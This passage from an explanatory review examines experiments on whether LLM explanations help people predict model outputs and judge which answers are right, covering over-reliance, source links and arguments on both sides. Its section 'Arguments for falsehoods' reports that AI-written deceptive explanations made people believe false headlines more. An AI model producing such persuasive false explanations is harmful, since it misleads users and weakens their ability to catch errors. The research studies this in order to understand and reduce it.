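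The researchers conclude that explanations help users predict summaries. But they did not test how well users predict without explanations, and the prompt asked for general explanations that would fit many articles. Readers can expect a news summary to include the key event without being told. The low medical scores are also hard to interpret, because GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly.

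Medical advice may be harder to predict because small details can change it. The paper's example is someone who sometimes gets chest pain when exercising. A model might advise warming up properly and exercising less intensely. If the person adds that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might attribute the pain to the caffeine and advise them to stop taking the supplement. An explanation of the first answer would not help a reader predict the second.

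### The illusion of understanding

Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident without becoming much more accurate. People can also be satisfied with explanations that contain no useful information, which psychologists call *placebic*. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared placebic explanations with informative ones, which they call *actionable*.

In one study, 189 participants chose the age at which people in invented cases should start claiming US Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money in total. Everyone practised on ten cases and afterwards saw the correct ages, which came from an online calculator. One group saw only the correct ages, a second also received "placebic" explanations, and a third received "actionable" ones. The researchers wrote the explanations, and no language model was involved. For someone who should wait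 until 70, the placebic explanation was that "filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run", which only restates the answer. The actionable explanation was that this person will live long and should therefore file later to get higher monthly payments.

All three groups then took a test of ten new cases without explanations.

| Group | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.87 years |
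| Placebic explanation | 3.05 years |
| Actionable explanation | 2.52 years |

The actionable group made significantly smaller errors than the placebic group, but its advantage over the group without explanations was not quite significant (p = 0.07). It earned significantly higher bonuses for accuracy than both other groups. Yet the two groups with explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI agent that appeared to provide them. The study could not establish whether their ratings of how much the explanations had helped were different or equivalent.

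Participants who did better in the test also tended to rate the explanations as more helpful. However, they gave these ratings after seeing their test results and may have credited the explanations for a good score, so the correlation may not support the use of ratings.

Shymanski and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Chromik and colleagues, in which non-specialists read explanations of single predictions and then overestimated how well they understood the model. They rated their understanding lower once they had to answer questions about the model. A prediction test can therefore correct such overestimates as well as reveal them.

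However, ratings remain the usual measure. In the healthcare review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, just over half of the studies that assessed understanding relied on self-report alone. About half of the studies that used only quantitative methods had 16 participants or fewer, too few to detect modest benefits. One reviewed study asked users to rate how well they understood when and why a clinical tool might give a wrong recommendation. The researchers could have tested this by showing users cases and asking which ones the tool would get wrong.

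## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

A doctor who consults a chatbot must decide which answers to accept and which to reject. This requires judging whether an answer is right, whereas predicting a model's answers does not. Accepting a wrong answer is called *over-reliance*, and rejecting a right one is called *under-reliance*. An explanation could reduce both, but it could also reduce one while increasing the other.

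### Why accuracy alone can mislead

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 medical questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, readers accept 60% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Explanations raise both figures by 15 points, to 75% and 65%.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 48 | 60 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 10 | 7 |
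| Correct decisions (of 100) | 58 | 67 |

The explanations seem to have helped only because they made readers more willing to accept the chatbot's answers. Readers became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and simply urging them to trust the chatbot might have had the same effect. If the chatbot had been right on 50 questions, readers would have made 55 correct decisions with or without explanations. If it had been right on only 20, explanations would have reduced their correct decisions from 52 to 43.

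In general, if the model is right with probability p, and people accept a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones, then

accuracy = p · a + (1 − p) · (1 − b)

If an explanation makes people accept right and wrong answers more often by the same amount d, their accuracy changes by (2p − 1) · d, where p is the share of the model's answers that are right. Accuracy therefore rises whenever the model is right more than half the time, even though people are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers need to report the two acceptance rates separately, as Marusich and colleagues did in their exploratory analysis.

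Even these two figures include people who already agreed with the model before they saw its answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, therefore ask people for their own answer first and leave out the cases where it matches the model's. They then calculate an *appropriate reliance ratio*:

ratio = share of good advice followed / share of bad advice followed

A ratio of 1 means people follow good and bad advice equally often. The ratio can also rise when people trust all advice less. For example, if people go from following 60% of good advice and 40% of bad advice to following 40% and 20%, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2, although the gap stays at 20 points.

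### How well readers spot errors

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much people can tell from an explanation when they know little about the subject. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answer and, in most cases, its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The answers to exam questions came from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and the answers to trivia questions came from a version of GPT-4o.

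The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which users don't normally see. For exam questions, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen option, and for trivia, the probability it gave to "true" when asked to check its answer. The table shows the chance that a right answer received a higher figure than a wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers of its explanations |
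|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities therefore contained information about errors that readers could not get from the explanations. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right, particularly on exam questions. This may be partly due to the choice of questions, which the researchers had spread evenly over the levels of model confidence. As a result, the models got only 50% to 63% right, perhaps fewer than readers expected. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

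A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. People were more confident in an answer after a long explanation than after a short one, and least confident after a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But long explanations did not help them spot errors (0.54, versus 0.57 for bare statements).

The wording had a more useful effect, as people lowered their estimates of the model's accuracy when an explanation began with "I am not sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, these estimates were much closer to its real accuracy. Yet people's own exam answers were no more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know the right one. Across the exam experiments, people who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected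 were right 39% of the time.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people answer questions with the help of ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of these the participant ended up agreeing with it. People seemed to base their decisions on the explanation, any contradictions in it, and the sources.

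The researchers then tested these influences on 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a reply from an invented assistant called Theta. The reply gave a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, so half of the answers were wrong. The researchers had ChatGPT write the explanations and told it which answer to defend, so the explanations are arguments for an answer rather than accounts of how a model reached it.

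| Theta's reply | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right answers (by 11.0 points) and wrong ones (by 4.6), but the researchers do not report the difference between these increases as significant. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.0, and this difference was significant. When replies had both explanations and sources, most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers disappeared.

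Without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so many people in the study probably already believed the wrong answer. They did not ask participants for their own answer first, so the 78.2% includes people who would have been wrong without Theta. The differences between the rows are therefore better evidence of Theta's influence than the percentages themselves.

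Participants also rated how well each reply justified its answer. Replies with an explanation but no sources scored 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. When the answer was wrong, an explanation cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still mostly answered wrongly, but they gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. People chose for themselves whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. But Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

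Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One gave the answer "yes" to the question about Brazil, but put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes the share about half. People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. Because the researchers had not planted the contradictions, the three questions where they occurred may have differed from the others in other ways too. But 19 participants wrote that they disagreed with Theta when its replies were contradictory.

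### Arguments for falsehoods

An AI system can make a false statement more believable by giving a reason to believe it than by only labelling it true. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, sometimes incorrectly, and participants could revise their rating. Some saw only the label, and others also saw a reason GPT-3 had written to support it.

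When the system labelled a false headline as true, belief in it rose by 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32. When it labelled a true headline as false, belief fell by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. The researchers had selected explanations that were closely related to the headlines and not repetitive, so typical GPT-3 text might have had less effect. Newer models, however, may argue more convincingly.

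False explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers suggest that novelty and emotional content may be responsible, as with fake news. But many participants may already have been leaning towards the correct rating, which would have left honest explanations less room to change their ratings.

False explanations that did not logically support their conclusions were 0.35 points less convincing than logically valid ones when they defended false headlines, but not significantly less convincing when they attacked true headlines. People who rated their knowledge of the topic highly were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading an explanation for it.

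### Arguments on both sides

A *dual explanation* argues both for and against the model's answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared dual explanations with the kinds of text that chatbots usually show. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each in physics, chemistry and mathematics from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants had studied these subjects, but the problems were too hard for most of them to solve. They judged whether DeepSeek-R1's answer to each problem was right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Four of the eight answers each participant saw were wrong.

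There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers. The others also saw one of these:

- R1's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace by GPT-4o mini
- a one-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek-V3 argued that the answer was right
- a dual explanation, with up to 250 words on each side

In the table, recall is the share of right answers that people accepted, and precision is the share of accepted answers that were right. Some figures differ by about a point between the paper's tables, but the figures below are consistent with one another.

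| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 52.7% | 53.1% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.4% | 57.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 56.1% | 58.0% |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 59.1% | 60.4% |

Traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about as much as dual explanations did. The gap between acceptance of right answers and acceptance of wrong ones was 21.0 points with traces, 20.8 with dual explanations and 6.2 with the answer alone. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. Summaries, like dual explanations, led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though the changes were smaller. Only one-sided explanations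 increased acceptance of wrong answers, and they increased acceptance of right answers more. These figures do not support the researchers' conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only dual explanations improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The paper's main measure, *false trust*, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong (100% minus precision). False trust was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw only the answer, and lower with every kind of explanation. Yet according to the introduction, traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it.

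False trust also depends on how often the model is wrong. If R1 had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, false trust would have been 7% to 9% in all five groups. Participants would have judged 72% of answers correctly with traces and 66% with dual explanations. Accepting right answers would have mattered more because there would have been fewer wrong ones to catch.

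Participants given dual explanations accepted the smallest share of wrong answers, 46.9%, which could make dual explanations a good choice where errors do serious harm. But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, and the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 37% to 57%. In an analysis that allowed for differences between people and problems, participants with dual explanations accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than those with one-sided explanations (p = 0.017). The differences from the answer alone (p = 0.16), traces (p = 0.14) and summaries (p = 0.47) were not significant.

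In the same analysis, dual explanations made judgments significantly more accurate than the answer alone did (p = 0.03). A simpler comparison in the paper's appendix gives weaker evidence, with a confidence interval from a 2.6-point loss in accuracy to a 17-point gain.

Dual explanations may help partly by making people more doubtful of every answer. Compared with one-sided explanations, they lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11.1 points but also lowered acceptance of right answers by 6.3 points. In one example, R1 had found the correct value of an integral. The arguments against its answer listed mistakes that anyone might make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 at one step, and such warnings apply equally well to right and wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the arguments, saw only the problem and the answer, so it could not look for a real mistake in R1's working.

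Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of one-sided explanations, 72% of dual ones, 64% of summaries and 57% of traces. Traces also came last in the survey by Bhambri and colleagues. Yet the trace was the only one of the four texts that R1 wrote while working towards its answer. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the one-sided explanations, which were rated highest, without seeing any of R1's reasoning.

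People who saw traces seem to have taken a feeling of understanding as a sign that the answer was right. They accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. The published rates imply that R1 was wrong in 45% of the cases where people found the trace helpful and 56% of the cases where they didn't, so the feeling was only a weak guide to whether an answer was right.

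### Warnings and withheld answers

Bo and colleagues tested whether changing the way advice appears would improve people's decisions. Their 400 participants each answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. After giving their own answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was wrong half the time. One group saw GPT-4o's answer with an explanation, and the other three saw a modified version:

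- a disclaimer that reminded people to verify the information
- red and pink highlighting on words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability
- an argument that left out the final answer, so that people had to work it out

On the logic questions, highlighting and leaving out the answer each significantly reduced how often people followed bad advice. People also followed good advice less often, but not significantly so. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the appropriate reliance ratio. None of the three changes improved it for the jars, so the evidence that the disclaimer works comes from two logic questions. Bo and colleagues also warn that users may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears with every answer.

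Participants got many questions wrong because they followed wrong advice or ignored right advice. They answered 36.0% of the logic questions correctly on their own and 46.1% after seeing GPT-4o's advice. They would have scored about 50% by always following the advice, and 62.1% by always choosing correctly between their own answer and GPT-4o's. Their confidence was not a reliable sign of whether they had chosen well. In some conditions, it rose more when they were wrong about whether to follow the advice than when they were right.

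### Making errors cheaper to check

These experiments suggest that explanations are most useful when they make errors easier to find. Suppose a doctor thinks a chatbot's answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that acting on a wrong answer would waste an hour. A check that is sure to catch the error would save six minutes on average. If the check means searching the patient's record for 20 minutes, the doctor will reasonably skip it. An explanation that points to the relevant line might cut the search to one minute, making the check worthwhile.

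An explanation that merely sounds convincing can have the opposite effect. If it lowers the doctor's estimate of the chance of error to 1%, a check seems worth only 36 seconds, even though the real chance of error has not changed. This could be why people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues wanted to ask fewer follow-up questions after reading an explanation.

An explanation can make an answer easier to check. With the contradictory explanation about Brazil, readers could check the answer by dividing 213 million by 430 million instead of searching the web. But this only helps people who do the check, and most participants who saw a contradictory explanation still accepted the wrong answer.

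Checking each statement also won't reveal what an explanation has left out. In the heart-disease case, a one-sided explanation could mention the man's chest pain and flat ST segment, both of which are in the record, and omit his normal cholesterol. A dual explanation would help if it included the cholesterol, because that is specific evidence the doctor can weigh. A general reminder that electrocardiograms are easy to misread would help much less.

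Experts can check more claims than lay people, and usually faster, so explanations might help them more, but none of these five experiments tested professionals at their own work. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they knew how to solve each problem. When participants said they knew the answer immediately, they judged R1's answers correctly 80% of the time with the answer alone, 77% with a one-sided explanation and 62% with a dual one. When they said they might be able to solve the problem given more time, they judged correctly 47% of the time with the answer alone, 61% with a one-sided explanation and 64% with a dual one. These comparisons rest on small groups and on participants' own assessment of their knowledge, but they raise the possibility that arguments against an answer help people who are unsure and mislead some who would otherwise have judged it correctly.
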